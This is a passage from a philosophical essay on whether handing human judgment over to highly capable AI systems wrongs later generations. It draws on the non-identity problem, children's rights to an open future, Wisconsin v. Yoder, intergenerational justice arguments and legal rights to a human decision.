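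Gardner defends a different account, which returns to a comparison, now between the actual world and one in which the same person exists without the condition. If she would be better off without it in the respect it affects, the condition is a harm, and whoever caused it harmed her, even if nobody could have brought about that other world. A successor would presumably be better off in respect of judgment if she could judge, so on this account the handover harmed her.

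Boonin replies that this makes everybody a victim. Everyone is mortal and born without X-ray vision or the ability to read minds. If people would be better off without these limitations, their parents harmed them by conceiving them.

Judgment does seem different from X-ray vision. The successor has a healthy brain and speaks a language, and with good teachers she would have learned to judge as her great-grandmother did, whereas no upbringing could have taught Xavier to see through walls. Boonin doubts that such distinctions matter, because the wronged child in his standard example could not have avoided her condition either. There, Wilma can conceive now and have a blind daughter, Pebbles, or take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. Pebbles could never have had sight. But nothing about a successor's conception prevents her from judging, so it is more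 natural to say that she lacks something she ought to have had. It is less clear whether anyone deprived her of it, since by the time she was born nobody was left who could have taught her.

Boonin's more serious objection is that harm in Gardner's sense may not matter morally. Pebbles would have to tell her mother that her mother did the best she could for her, but that things would have gone better in a world her mother could not have produced. That doesn't seem to entitle Pebbles to resentment or an apology. The successor's complaint against the first generation would be much the same.

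Woollard, in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, thinks that harms matter even when they leave the victim no worse off, but that benefits to others can justify such harms more easily. Suppose that Barney is about to shoot Victor dead and nobody can stop him. Adam can save Sarah's life, but only by doing something that, as a side effect, kills Victor before Barney does. Woollard thinks Adam may do this, but not merely to spare Sarah a scraped knee, so the harm to Victor counts for something even though he would have died anyway. If Victor had not been about to die, Adam would not be permitted to kill him even to save both Sarah and another person.

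If the successors suffer a harm of this kind, the lives that the AI systems save might well justify it. The many decisions that people delegated without saving anyone, only to spare themselves the trouble of thinking, are more like the scraped knee. People could have kept those decisions with little harm to anyone's health. But most of them individually did nothing to bring about the successors' condition, so the successors would have to object to all of them together.

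### Rights that nobody could have fulfilled

The successors may do better to argue that the handover violated their rights. A stranger who naps in your bed without permission wrongs you without harming you, so not every wrong involves a harm. James Woodward argued against Parfit with the case of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, yet it violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, similarly hold that to wrong someone is to discount her claims, even if that is only a predictable side effect of pursuing something else.

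Smith would have existed whether or not he got his ticket, so we also need a case in which the victim exists only because of the act that seems to wrong him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one from Gregory Kavka. A couple accept $50,000 from a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. Without the contract they would have conceived a different child or none, and we assume that the slave's life is worth living. Most people still think the couple act outrageously because of what they do to *this* child. A defender of rights can explain this by saying that everyone has a right not to be a slave, and that being given life does not cancel that right.

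Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, gives a version of the argument that would apply to judgment. If I know that a future child will be unable to enjoy some right and I bring her into existence anyway, I knowingly and avoidably put her in that position, and so violate the right. If children have a right to become able to judge, then a person who creates a successor knowing that she cannot become able to judge violates that right.

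On this argument, the blame falls mainly on the successors' parents rather than on the people who gave up judgment. Archard is concerned with those who play a direct part in a child's conception, chiefly her parents. A childless surgeon who handed her decisions to an AI system creates no one in this sense, although she did as much as anybody to bring about the successors' condition. The third-generation parents do create successors, but they can't judge and can't teach their children to. Critics of rights-based views raise the same difficulty about an enslaved couple who know that any child they have will be a slave. It is hard to believe that they wrong the child by having it. A third-generation couple would have an even better defence, because their child will be comfortable and free.

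One reply is that the real wrong is exploitation. The couple who sell their child gain unfairly from the child, while the enslaved couple do not. On this view, the first generation might have exploited its successors by enjoying the benefits of delegation and leaving them the burdens. But the successors benefit too, and for longer, so it is difficult to show that the first generation took more than a fair share.

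It is also unclear whether the right exists. Parfit denies that later people have a right to a share of any particular resource. If we used up a resource but invented technology that gave our successors the same range of opportunities without it, he thinks there would be no objection. The handover is nearly this case, with judgment as the resource and AI systems as the technology. If people wanted judgment only for the sake of sound verdicts and diagnoses, AI systems replace it completely. If deciding things for oneself is an opportunity of its own, the successors have lost one, though they may have gained others. Parfit allows that people might have a right to as good a quality of life as other generations have. But he also describes a milder form of depletion, after which later people still live much better than we do. He thinks no plausible theory of rights would entitle them to an even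 better life. The successors also live better than people did before the handover, at least in everything other than judgment.

Parfit's best-known reply to the appeal to rights is that the people concerned might waive them. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man wrote angrily to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when he was born, and their early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and resented the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never existed. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply that he waived it. The successors are also glad to be alive, so they could make the same reply. Parfit concedes that we cannot assume everyone in this position would waive the right, so the appeal to rights may still provide some objection.

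This reply is weaker when applied to the successors than to the man who wrote to *The Times*. He could weigh his childhood against the rest of his life and decide that he bore his mother no grudge. Deciding whether to waive a right takes judgment, and a successor would have to ask an AI system whether she should. If the right is to become able to judge, violating it deprives her of the ability she would need to waive it.

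A critic could fall back on a hypothetical waiver. Surgeons assume that an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery would consent to it, and nobody says that they violate her rights by operating. Similarly, we might ask what a successor would say if she could weigh the matter properly. She would probably be glad that she exists, but she might still resent the terms of her existence. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, grants that future people who have to read by candlelight must acknowledge that we could not have conserved resources for them, but he also holds that a child who is glad to have been born has not thereby given up her birthright. To resent lacking judgment, however, the successor would have to imagine having it, and she might decide on reflection that the terms were rather good.

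### Wronging whoever comes next

On Rahul Kumar's view, as Boonin reports it, the right that Wilma violates belongs to "Wilma's child", whoever that turns out to be. It entitles that child to have Wilma give proper weight to her child's vital interests when she decides when to conceive. *Navigating Nonidentity* explains the approach in terms of Scanlon's contractualism. We consider a *type* of person, described in general terms, and ask whether someone of that type could reject the principle we act on. If so, we wrong whichever person turns out to belong to the type. A delegator would therefore owe something to "the people of the third generation", even though he could not know who they would be and his choice would affect who they were.

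Boonin argues that no reading of "Wilma's child" shows that Wilma violated her child's right to proper consideration. If the phrase means whichever particular child she has, then Pebbles holds the right, but Wilma did as well by Pebbles as anyone could. If it means the position of being Wilma's child, Wilma may have filled that position badly, but a position has no right to consideration. Boonin also considers combining the two, so that Pebbles has a right about how Wilma fills the position, but he finds this arbitrary. Bob has a right that a stranger, Sue, not read his emails, but no right that she not read another stranger's.

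Kumar's approach has an answer to the waiver objection. The right protects Wilma's child as a type, so Pebbles cannot waive it just because she is glad to exist. Boonin replies that if Pebbles really has the right, it is hard to see why she could not waive it. Katz thinks that contractualism can show that an act is wrong despite the non-identity problem, but that it does not follow that the act wrongs any particular person. This distinction matters here because a duty to the third generation as a type, which gives no member of it a complaint of her own, is close to an undirected duty.

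Another version suits officials better than parents. Caspar Hare imagines Tess, a safety regulator whose rules make car accidents less severe but also change who has them. She seems to have a duty to look after "the accident victim", whoever that may be. Boonin thinks Tess has this duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, so it does not carry over to Wilma. But an education minister did agree to look after the country's pupils, whoever they turned out to be, and the head of a medical school did the same for its students. If they let the teaching of judgment lapse, they may have failed in their jobs, but it would take a further argument to show that they failed a particular pupil who would not have been born if they had done better.

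Even if Kumar is right, a person of the third generation might not reject the principle that allowed the handover. She has to consider it from a general standpoint, without knowing who she will be, and compare a life without judgment under excellent decisions with a life with judgment under worse ones. She could reasonably object to the first life if being able to judge mattered enough to her. But people of her type also need surgeons, and some of them would die under the worse decisions.

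### Accepting that the successors have no complaint

Boonin accepts that Wilma does nothing wrong, a conclusion most philosophers try to avoid. He thinks our reaction to such cases comes from habit, because a low quality of life is usually a sign that somebody made a person worse off, and we find it hard to remember that in these unusual cases nobody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers who feel sure they have in mind the distinction between a low quality of life and being made worse off still think it wrong to deplete the resources. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* notes that Boonin's solution apparently has other implications that seem even harder to believe, as he acknowledges.

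Boonin's view is easier to accept about the handover than about almost any of the standard cases. The successors are not blind, poor or enslaved, so we don't have to overlook any suffering to agree with him. We need only accept that people with good lives have no complaint about decisions without which they would never have lived. Accepting this doesn't affect the holdouts' complaint. Someone could also accept it but reject Boonin's premise that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, and argue that the handover was wrong because it led to a worse future.

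### Eighty without judgment or seventy with it

Parfit took this approach to resource depletion. He proposed that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle applies even when the outcomes contain different people, because it does not require that either outcome be worse for anyone, and it explains why the community should conserve its resources.

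Parfit's principle may not count against the handover. Suppose that after the handover there are 100 successors whose lives go well to the level of 80. Without it, 100 different people would have lived at 70, and they would have been able to judge. These levels measure everything that makes a life go well except judging, including health, safety and friendship. The successors' total is 100 × 80 = 8,000 points and the others' is 100 × 70 = 7,000, so the handover is better by Parfit's principle. If judgment adds *j* points to the value of each life that contains it, the others' total becomes 100 × (70 + *j*), which is more than 8,000 only if *j* is greater than 10.

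The extra points could come from judging making a person's own life go better, from its having value in itself, or from both. If it is worth 6 points to each person who does it and another 5 in itself, the total is 11 and the handover comes out slightly worse. To reach the same conclusion, someone who thinks that the successors personally miss nothing would have to put the impersonal value alone above 10 points per life. If that value belongs to the survival of the practice and not to each life, the number of people also matters. A practice worth 2,000 points would outweigh the difference of 1,000 between our two groups, but not the difference of 10,000 there would be if each group had 1,000 members.

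The gap of 10 points reflects how much better the AI systems decide than people would have, but we have stipulated only that they decide at least as well. If they were barely better and the successors lived at 71, we would have to condemn the handover for any value of *j* above 1. So the impersonal objection gets weaker as the systems improve.

The number of people can also change the result for reasons that have nothing to do with judgment. If the people who judge would have had larger families, there might have been 120 of them at 70, for a total of 8,400. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would then prefer the world without the handover even if judgment were worth nothing, while one who takes the average would still prefer the handover. Parfit's principle does not apply when the numbers differ. He hoped for a better theory that would cover such cases, which he called Theory X, but his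 later work did not supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle from Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, under which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. If existing at 80 is a greater benefit than existing at 70, the handover is better in both ways when each group has the original 100 people.

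The successors would have trouble showing comparative harm even without the non-identity problem. Parfit suggests checking this by imagining that the same people would exist whatever we did. If the same 100 people would live either at 80 without judgment or at 70 with it, the handover makes each of them 10 points better off, unless being able to judge is worth more than 10 points to them.

Parfit believes that in cases like these it makes no moral difference whether the same people would exist. He imagines two medical programmes, each preventing 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born without it. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born instead. He judges the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, a handover that made later lives worse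 would be no less objectionable because it also changed who lived them, and one that made later lives better would be no more objectionable for that reason.

Many people will still hesitate over the comparison of 80 with 70, and a case from Woollard might explain why. Suppose our pollution causes disease and war in 300 years, but what people learn from coping with them enables scientists to avert a much larger disaster a century later. Overall, those who live will be considerably better off than those who would otherwise have lived. If Parfit's principle were the only consideration, we should pollute without hesitation. Woollard takes our uncertainty about this as evidence that we also have a reason not to harm the people who suffer the disease and war, whether or not they would otherwise have existed.

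The handover has no victims as obvious as these, so a similar hesitation about it must have another source. That may be the value of judgment, or a suspicion that the successors' lives are worse than a score of 80 suggests. Woollard, reviewing a book by Rivka Weinberg, reports the view that future children have no interest in existing but a significant interest in avoiding harm. If that is right, a successor's good life does not make up for a harm that comes with it. The successor would still have to show that being unable to judge is a harm.

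The reply that a later person would otherwise never have existed applies only to what people did before her conception. If the last school that taught judgment closed when she was four, she does not owe her existence to its closing.

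## What each generation owes the children it raises

If a girl is four when the last school that taught judgment closes, the adults around her cannot use the non-identity problem to excuse failing to teach her, because she already exists. Nobody is born able to judge, so if they don't teach her, she will grow up without an ability she would otherwise have had.

Meeting the child's claim also requires much less than meeting the holdout's, since she needs only teachers and some practice. A hospital can run on AI advice while its doctors' children learn to weigh reasons, and she can delegate as much as she likes once she has grown up. So the lives the systems save are not a reason against teaching her. Her parents' consent doesn't weaken her claim either, because they could waive only their own claims.

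The girl still has to show that somebody owes her this ability, since children have no claim to everything that people once knew how to do. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables, and no child has a complaint about that. But parents who let a healthy child grow up illiterate wrong the child, even though an adult who never opens a book again wrongs nobody. She needs a reason to think that judgment is more like reading than like using logarithm tables.

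### Rights held in trust

Feinberg offered such a reason in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Adults have rights that small children cannot yet use, such as the right to practise the religion of their choice. Feinberg argued that children hold these rights in trust until they grow up, and that others can violate them in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so later. Feinberg says the child's options must stay open until he is a "self-determining adult capable of deciding among them", in a passage that Millum quotes in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*.

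This seems to fit the girl well. As an adult she will have a right to decide where to live and whether to have an operation, but she won't be able to use it when the decision calls for judgment. Nobody has removed anything from her brain, but parents can also wrong a child by keeping him from learning a skill. If they never let a baby out of his cot, for example, he might not learn to walk.

Millum doubts that Feinberg's argument works. Cutting off a baby's legs would be wrong even if he were never going to walk, because it violates a right he already has, so the example may make the right held in trust look stronger than it is. The baby also loses a capacity, which is worse than losing some of the walks he might have taken. The argument from autonomy has a further gap, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen,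 it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no autonomy yet, and the fact that we will have to respect it later doesn't imply that we must respect it now.

These criticisms do little to weaken the girl's complaint, because it is about a capacity. Millum thinks most philosophers accept that children have a claim to develop into adults who can reason about what to do in light of their own values. The serious disputes are about which skills and options to give them, and how far parents may shape what they want. Millum also notes that a right to develop a capacity includes a right to the practice it takes, since nobody could learn to speak without practising. In a later paper, *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum denies that children have a distinctive right to an open future, but accepts that the child's interests or other rights justify some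 of the claims made in its name. The girl could therefore appeal directly to her interest in learning to judge, without mentioning an open future.

### Three Amish families

The best-known test of a child's right to an open future is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are a Christian community that keeps apart from modern society and lives mostly by farming. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to two Amish churches in Green County, Wisconsin, took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15. State law required attendance until 16, and the county court fined each man five dollars. They argued that high school would teach their children worldly values and endanger the whole family's salvation.

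The Court held that the constitutional protection of religious freedom prevented Wisconsin from compelling the parents to send their children to high school. The state had argued that education prepares children to support themselves and take part in democracy. The Court agreed, but thought one or two more years would add little for children who were already learning to farm and keep house in a community that had supported itself for more than two centuries.

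Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish tradition to become one. Only Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified, and she said that her religion was her sole reason for leaving school. Douglas therefore accepted the result for her father but not for the other two fathers, since no court had asked their children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, what they wanted. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, that the children were not parties to the case, and that nothing in the record showed that they disagreed with their parents. The United Nations later took up a principle like Douglas's in Article 12 of its 1989 convention on children's rights, which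 covers children's views on matters that affect them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes, a legal right does not settle whether children have the corresponding moral right.

*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) reports that Feinberg thought the decision was not mistaken and preferred Justice Byron White's opinion to Douglas's. White had joined the majority because the difference between eight and ten years of school was fairly small, while the Amish practice mattered greatly to the sect's survival. He added that the case would have been very different if the parents had forbidden all schooling. Bandman finds Feinberg's position puzzling, since a child who misses those two years may never go on to college. He instead proposes a right to develop, which would give children a claim to care and enlightenment as well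 as freedom.

The girl in the handover has a better case than the Amish children had. They were learning to run farms and households, and in late adolescence each would decide whether to accept baptism and the church's rules, so they presumably got a fair amount of practice in judging even though they had few options. The girl will have many options but no practice, which puts her closer to the situation White said he would treat differently. The parents in the handover also have a weaker defence than the Amish parents had. The Court stressed that only a religious claim could succeed, and that rejecting modern values for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Parents who stop teaching judgment because it no longer seems useful are even further from a religious claim.

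But Douglas's remedy would not help her much. If a court asks a fourteen-year-old girl whether she wants to learn to judge, her answer carries weight only if she has already begun to learn. Otherwise she will probably ask the AI system what to say. As with a first language, adults have to start teaching her to judge before she can have a considered opinion about whether to learn.

### Which futures an upbringing must keep open

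Critics of Feinberg often object that no upbringing can keep every future open. Millum imagines a religious sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter for free, but Graeme refuses, so she can never join. In another example, Shamina takes a good job in a different city, where her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Both parents have closed off options, but it is hard to believe that either has violated a child's rights. Keeping as many options open as possible would also be ruinously expensive. Adults have a right to publish newspapers and broadcast their opinions on television, and no state could give every eighteen-year-old the means to do both.

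It isn't even clear how to count futures. An Amish childhood makes it hard to become an oceanographer, but a childhood in Chicago makes it about as hard to become fully Amish. Millum finds it plausible that children are instead entitled to a *reasonable* range of options, but points out that we then need another principle to decide which options matter, and the right to an open future does not supply one.

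Judgment may be an exception, because it is the means of choosing among possible futures rather than one of them. Never learning the violin closes off one career, whereas a child who never learns to judge may have every career open to her and still be unable to weigh them against each other. Anyone who wants to keep futures open so that the grown child can choose among them therefore has a reason to teach her judgment first, however wide the range.

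A successor has only her likes and dislikes to go on when choosing a career, whatever her age. A sceptic could reply that she still chooses, since the system describes ten careers and she picks the one she likes the sound of. Plenty of people today have chosen a career with no more thought than that. But they could have thought harder, and they can reconsider at forty, when they have found out what the work is like.

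The sceptic could also say that the system would choose better than the child would. Feinberg based the right to an open future on the child's self-determination and her self-fulfilment. Self-fulfilment is a weak ground in the handover, since a system that has observed her from birth may be more reliable than she is at finding a life that fulfils her. The case for teaching her then rests mainly on self-determination, which will not persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives turn out.

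Unlike the proposal to make judgment part of a decent minimum for any human life, this argument does not imply that a child's life falls below that minimum if an intellectual disability will always prevent her from judging. Nobody withheld the ability from her, and her parents owe her help with what she can learn.

### A chain through living children

Adults' obligations to the children around them could also protect people who will live much later. Howarth developed this idea in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992) in response to the non-identity problem, with natural resources in mind. His moral premises are that people alive at the same time should have equal shares if they would benefit equally, and that it is wrong to put someone in a position where she cannot meet her obligations to a third person.

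He illustrates the argument with a society that lives on corn. Suppose the adults begin with 100 sacks. Whatever they don't eat grows by a quarter before the next generation needs it, and each generation needs 5 sacks for its members' lives to be barely worth living. Suppose the adults owe their living children an equal share, but owe people born later only lives worth living. They can then eat about 46.7 sacks and leave enough for their children to eat the same amount and for every later generation to get 5.

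The trouble comes when the children grow up and have children of their own. These are now real people, to whom they owe equal shares. So they must either eat less than their parents did or wrong their children, and Howarth's second premise says that their parents should not have forced that choice on them. A smaller excess would only postpone the problem. Whichever generation came just before the shortage would have to cut back, so the generation before it would have to cut back too, and so on to the first. In this example, every generation must eat 20 sacks, since the remaining 80 then grow back to 100:

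(100 − 20) × 1.25 = 100.

In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, Gheaus reaches a similar conclusion from the value of being a parent. Every child has a right to adequate life prospects, which include the chance to bring up children justly if she wants to. To do that, she must be able to give her own children the same chance, and so on without end. If we knowingly leave behind a world with "an expiry date on it", someone will eventually have to choose between having no children and having children she cannot treat justly. Gheaus thinks the argument depends on generations overlapping. If each generation of adults appeared just as the last one vanished, a generation might do no injustice by using everything up.

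We can replace corn with judgment in this argument. If parents owe it to their children to teach them to judge, each child also needs to be able to teach the next generation. A father who taught his daughter to judge but helped close every school and forum she would need to teach her own son would have met only part of what he owed her. Judgment is easier to pass on than corn in one way, because using it does not use it up. But corn can recover from a poor harvest, whereas if nobody in one generation learned to judge, the next would have no one to learn from.

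### Where the teaching stops

In the first generation of the handover, nearly every adult can judge, so each child has someone who could teach them to. Teaching them would take some effort, since parents no longer make many decisions that a child could watch. Parents might let a twelve-year-old decide how the family spends its holiday money, ask for the child's reasons, and make the child live with the result. The state could keep judgment as a school subject. If parents and the state do none of this, the children who grow up unable to judge have a complaint against particular people who were alive at the time and could easily have done better.

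By the time those children have children, some adults have learned to judge and then stopped, and others have never learned. Those who stopped may be out of practice, but they can still teach their children or find someone who still exercises judgment to do it. If they don't bother, they wrong their children just as their own parents' generation did. A mother who never learned cannot teach her son to weigh reasons. She could send him to his grandmother, a former magistrate, but she would first have to see why it mattered, and she cannot learn that from a rule. It is hard to blame her, but the officials of her generation who can still judge have less excuse.

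Finally, a child is born after the last person who could judge has died. No adult she meets could have taught her, so none of them is to blame for not teaching her. She could read the old court judgments and medical case reports, but they would probably not be enough. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about soldiers, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe good judgment as seeing a situation rightly, which comes more from character, training and experience than from rules. The people who could have kept the training going all acted before she was conceived, so her complaint against them faces the non-identity problem again.

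So the wrong falls mainly on the first generation of children nobody taught, and on later children only while somebody could still have taught them. Howarth's argument adds a second wrong to that first generation, because the adults who failed them also left them unable to do right by their own children. The chain protects remote generations as long as each generation meets its obligations, but it gives them no complaint of their own against the people who broke it.

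The second wrong is also open to dispute. If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, then a mother who cannot teach has no duty to teach, and so no one has left her with a duty she can't meet. This objection seems too quick. If a man slashes a father's tyres and the father cannot collect his daughter from school, the father is not to blame for her wait, but he still has a complaint against the man. Gheaus's version avoids the objection because it rests on people's interest in being good parents. But it faces another difficulty here, because the untaught mother sees nothing tragic in her situation, and it would be harsh to tell her that she ought not to have had her son.

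The break might come later if AI systems could teach judgment. Yao thinks AI can tutor patiently and simulate objections, but worries that simulation will replace the settings in which people test their reasons on one another. If machines can teach judgment, a parent in the third generation only has to ask for lessons. A system that served human interests and treated judgment as good for a child ought to suggest them without being asked. The ability would therefore die out only if machines cannot teach it or nobody wants the lessons. If nobody wants them, living adults did fail the latest generation, though they could hardly have known better.

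### How many people need to judge

Yao argues that human judgment is also needed to keep delegation to AI accountable. Even if an AI carried out every task flawlessly and had no authority to choose its goals, enough people would still have to be able to set ends, ask for reasons and assess them, challenge results, refuse or revise the arrangement, and take part in the practices that teach people to do all this. Yao calls the gradual loss of these abilities capacity dissolution. It differs from ordinary loss of skill, because someone can stop doing sums by hand without losing any real control over her life. It is also easy to miss, because the work keeps improving. A school receives better essays from students who can't defend them, and each success removes another chance to learn how to supervise the AI.

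Yao's argument about what accountability requires is conceptual, not empirical. It does not fully cover the peaceful handover, in which people also delegate the choice of goals and, as we have stipulated, something other than human vigilance keeps the systems answerable. A defender of the handover could say that this safeguard makes accountability to human beings unnecessary, but the first generation would be relying on it on behalf of children who could never check it.

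Yao thinks the capacity to judge can be spread among the people whom decisions affect, intermediaries such as teachers, doctors and caseworkers, and wider professional communities. Not everyone must be able to judge everything, but a few experts would not be enough, because most people would then have no usable way to get reasons or a remedy. Each child, however, has her own claim to be taught to judge. If a country taught only one child in ten, the other nine could complain that they had not been taught and that they had been treated unequally, even if the country managed to keep its hospitals accountable.

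Teaching every child to exercise judgment need not mean keeping AI out of the classroom. In one of Yao's examples, a student asks an AI for a counterargument and revises her claim in response. She may exercise more judgment than a student who writes a shallow paragraph unaided. Teachers could also ask pupils to defend a conclusion aloud or apply it to new facts. Maintaining this ability after school is harder. Yao thinks that people keep a capacity only if they have regular occasions to use it and institutions that make its use count. If so, people who had only school lessons might be able to judge at eighteen but lose the ability by forty, when their own children need teaching. The duty to children would then require leaving some real decisions to adults, though these could be about a playground or a village hall.

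### Content without judgment

A man of the third generation might find this concern baffling. He has never judged anything important, he has a good life, and he would not want the burden of judging. If he is content, it may seem that nobody owed him anything more.

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people's wants can shrink to fit what is available without their noticing, as in the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. When this happens, having what they want is little evidence of how well off they are. The economist Amartya Sen found an example in a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha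 Nussbaum described badly nourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them a basis for comparison.

The successors have nothing to compare their lives with either, so their contentment is weak evidence that they lack nothing, but that doesn't show that they lack something. A doctor could have found the widows ill but would find the successors well. We can call the successors' contentment an adaptation to deprivation only if we already believe that being unable to judge is a deprivation, so we can't use the adaptation to prove that it is one. And unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, the successors never wanted to judge.

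Overruling what people say about their own lives is also morally troubling. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's positive reports about their lives as mere adaptation when the dismissal assumes the point in dispute. A holdout who told a cheerful successor that he only thought he was happy would be doing much the same, and the successor could say nothing to prove her wrong.

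A person's approval of his own life is a poor test of how others raised him, because nearly every upbringing that succeeds on its own terms produces adults who approve of it. Ebels-Duggan observes in *Featured Philosop-her* that an open future must mean more than living by values one endorses, since Amish parents also want their children to endorse the values they live by.

While there are still teachers, children can be taught to judge without anyone deciding whether the contented man is mistaken. He can go on as he is, and his five-year-old daughter has no settled view to overrule. If she learns to judge, she may still grow up to agree with him. People who have learned can give it up later, as the delegators did, but people who never learned cannot start just by deciding to.

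## What rights-based remedies can and cannot reach

A person can have a good moral complaint and still get nothing from a court. A lawsuit over a violated right usually needs four things:

1. a claimant, who is either the person whose right is at stake or somebody who may speak for her;
2. a breach of a duty owed to that person;
3. a defendant who owed the duty;
4. an order that a court could make, and that would undo the wrong or make up for it.

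After the handover, most people with a grievance would have some of these but not all four.

### Who could sue, and for what

A person who regretted delegating her judgment could easily qualify as a claimant, since she could tell the court what she used to be able to do. She would have trouble proving a breach, because nobody took her judgment away. Her best case would be against a firm that knew its customers were losing this ability and didn't tell them, but she would lose if the firm had warned her. If she won, a court could order the firm to publish what it knows and pay for her retraining.

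A holdout could sue the state for closing a school that she and others were entitled to keep open with their share of the budget, or for barring her from the remaining jury places. A court could order the state to reopen the school or let her serve. But she mostly wants other people to judge with her, and courts are reluctant to order that kind of participation even when someone has promised it. In 1852 an English court forbade the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing at a rival theatre, but accepted that it could not make her sing at the one that had engaged her. Likewise, if four doctors broke an agreement to talk through every hard case with a fifth, a court might award the fifth damages, but it would not order the four to think the cases through with their colleague.

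A child whom nobody is teaching to exercise judgment has the strongest case of all, as long as some teachers are left. She is alive, her parents and the education ministry owe her an upbringing, and a court could order the ministry to provide lessons. In practice, though, small children can't sue by themselves, and the parents who would normally sue for her are among the people who failed her, so a grandmother or a public official would have to bring the case.

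By the third generation, everyone who closed the schools is dead, but the state that employed them still exists, and states do sometimes pay compensation for what they did generations ago. The claimant would have more trouble showing that the state breached a duty to her, because the closures came before her conception. She would also have trouble getting a useful court order, because no court can make a ministry provide lessons that nobody is able to give. No human judge would be able to weigh her case, so an AI system would have to decide whether she should have had the ability to decide such things herself.

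### What money can replace

The usual remedy in private law is money, usually enough to put the claimant where she would have been without the wrong. This standard gives an odd result when the claimant has lost the exercise of her own judgment. Suppose a successor would have earned €40,000 a year by relying on her own judgment and earns €43,000 by following the system's advice. She is €3,000 a year better off, so under this standard she would receive no compensation.

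Courts also award money for losses that have no price. A pianist who loses a finger may get damages for losing the music as well as for the cancelled concerts. The amount is largely a convention, but the money may still help her, because she can spend it on other things she cares about. A successor could also spend an award on things she likes. But if she wanted to use it well and the best use was unclear, she would have to ask the system.

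Lessons would be a better remedy than money because they would give the child what she lacks. But they have to come while she is still young and somebody can still teach her, and litigation is slow.

### How a waivable right runs out

If enough people waive a right, they can also ruin it for those who keep it. Suppose 1,000 patients a year at a hospital face a hard choice about surgery, and each has a legal right to have a human doctor decide with her. A doctor needs 200 such cases a year to keep his skills. At first every patient insists on the right, which is enough to keep five doctors skilled. Then 900 patients a year waive it. The other 100 still have the right, but even if one doctor sees them all, he gets only half the cases he needs, and in a few years he will no longer be good at helping them decide.

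In many countries a worker cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage, partly because each worker who did would make it harder for the others to refuse lower pay. A legislature could similarly forbid patients to waive their right to a human decision. But while the minimum wage usually leaves workers with more money, this ban could lead to patients' deaths when the better adviser is a machine.

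The best-known legal right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, but allows them if the person explicitly consents. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), considers the purposes people have given for this right, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He told the Oxford Faculty of Law, in *The algorithmic boss*, that Britain had repealed the safeguard and would have no general right to a human decision from January 2026.

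He doubts the right there partly because a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each automated decision, does not necessarily protect anyone from bias or error. This fits the worry that a doctor who checks a system better than herself will end up approving its advice without scrutiny. But this falls well short of showing that the right fails in every respect. A defendant who argues with a judge about his sentence may get something from the exchange that a loan applicant does not get from a clerk clicking "approve", so the right might be worth keeping in a few settings where a person actually decides.

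Adams-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency "before, after, and above the loop". This seems to mean that people would decide in advance what a hospital or an employer may use a system for, contest particular decisions afterwards, and supervise the system as a whole. All of this takes judgment, so the proposal would keep some people practised in it and give them important things to decide. But it would need even fewer people than a right to a human decision in every case, so it would do little to keep everyone else exercising judgment.

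The law could also move in the opposite direction. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, observes that many rules restrain the use of AI, while virtually none require it, even where evidence shows that it is the safest option. Lobel proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, when it outperforms people. In the handover, the systems decide at least as well as people do, and this right would apply wherever they decide better. It would also be easy to enforce. For example, a patient injured by a human surgeon could sue the hospital for not using an AI system, and the court could order the hospital to install one. If a country recognised both this right and a right to a human decision, claims for better decisions would usually be easier to win than claims for human ones.

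### Survivors, descendants and bands

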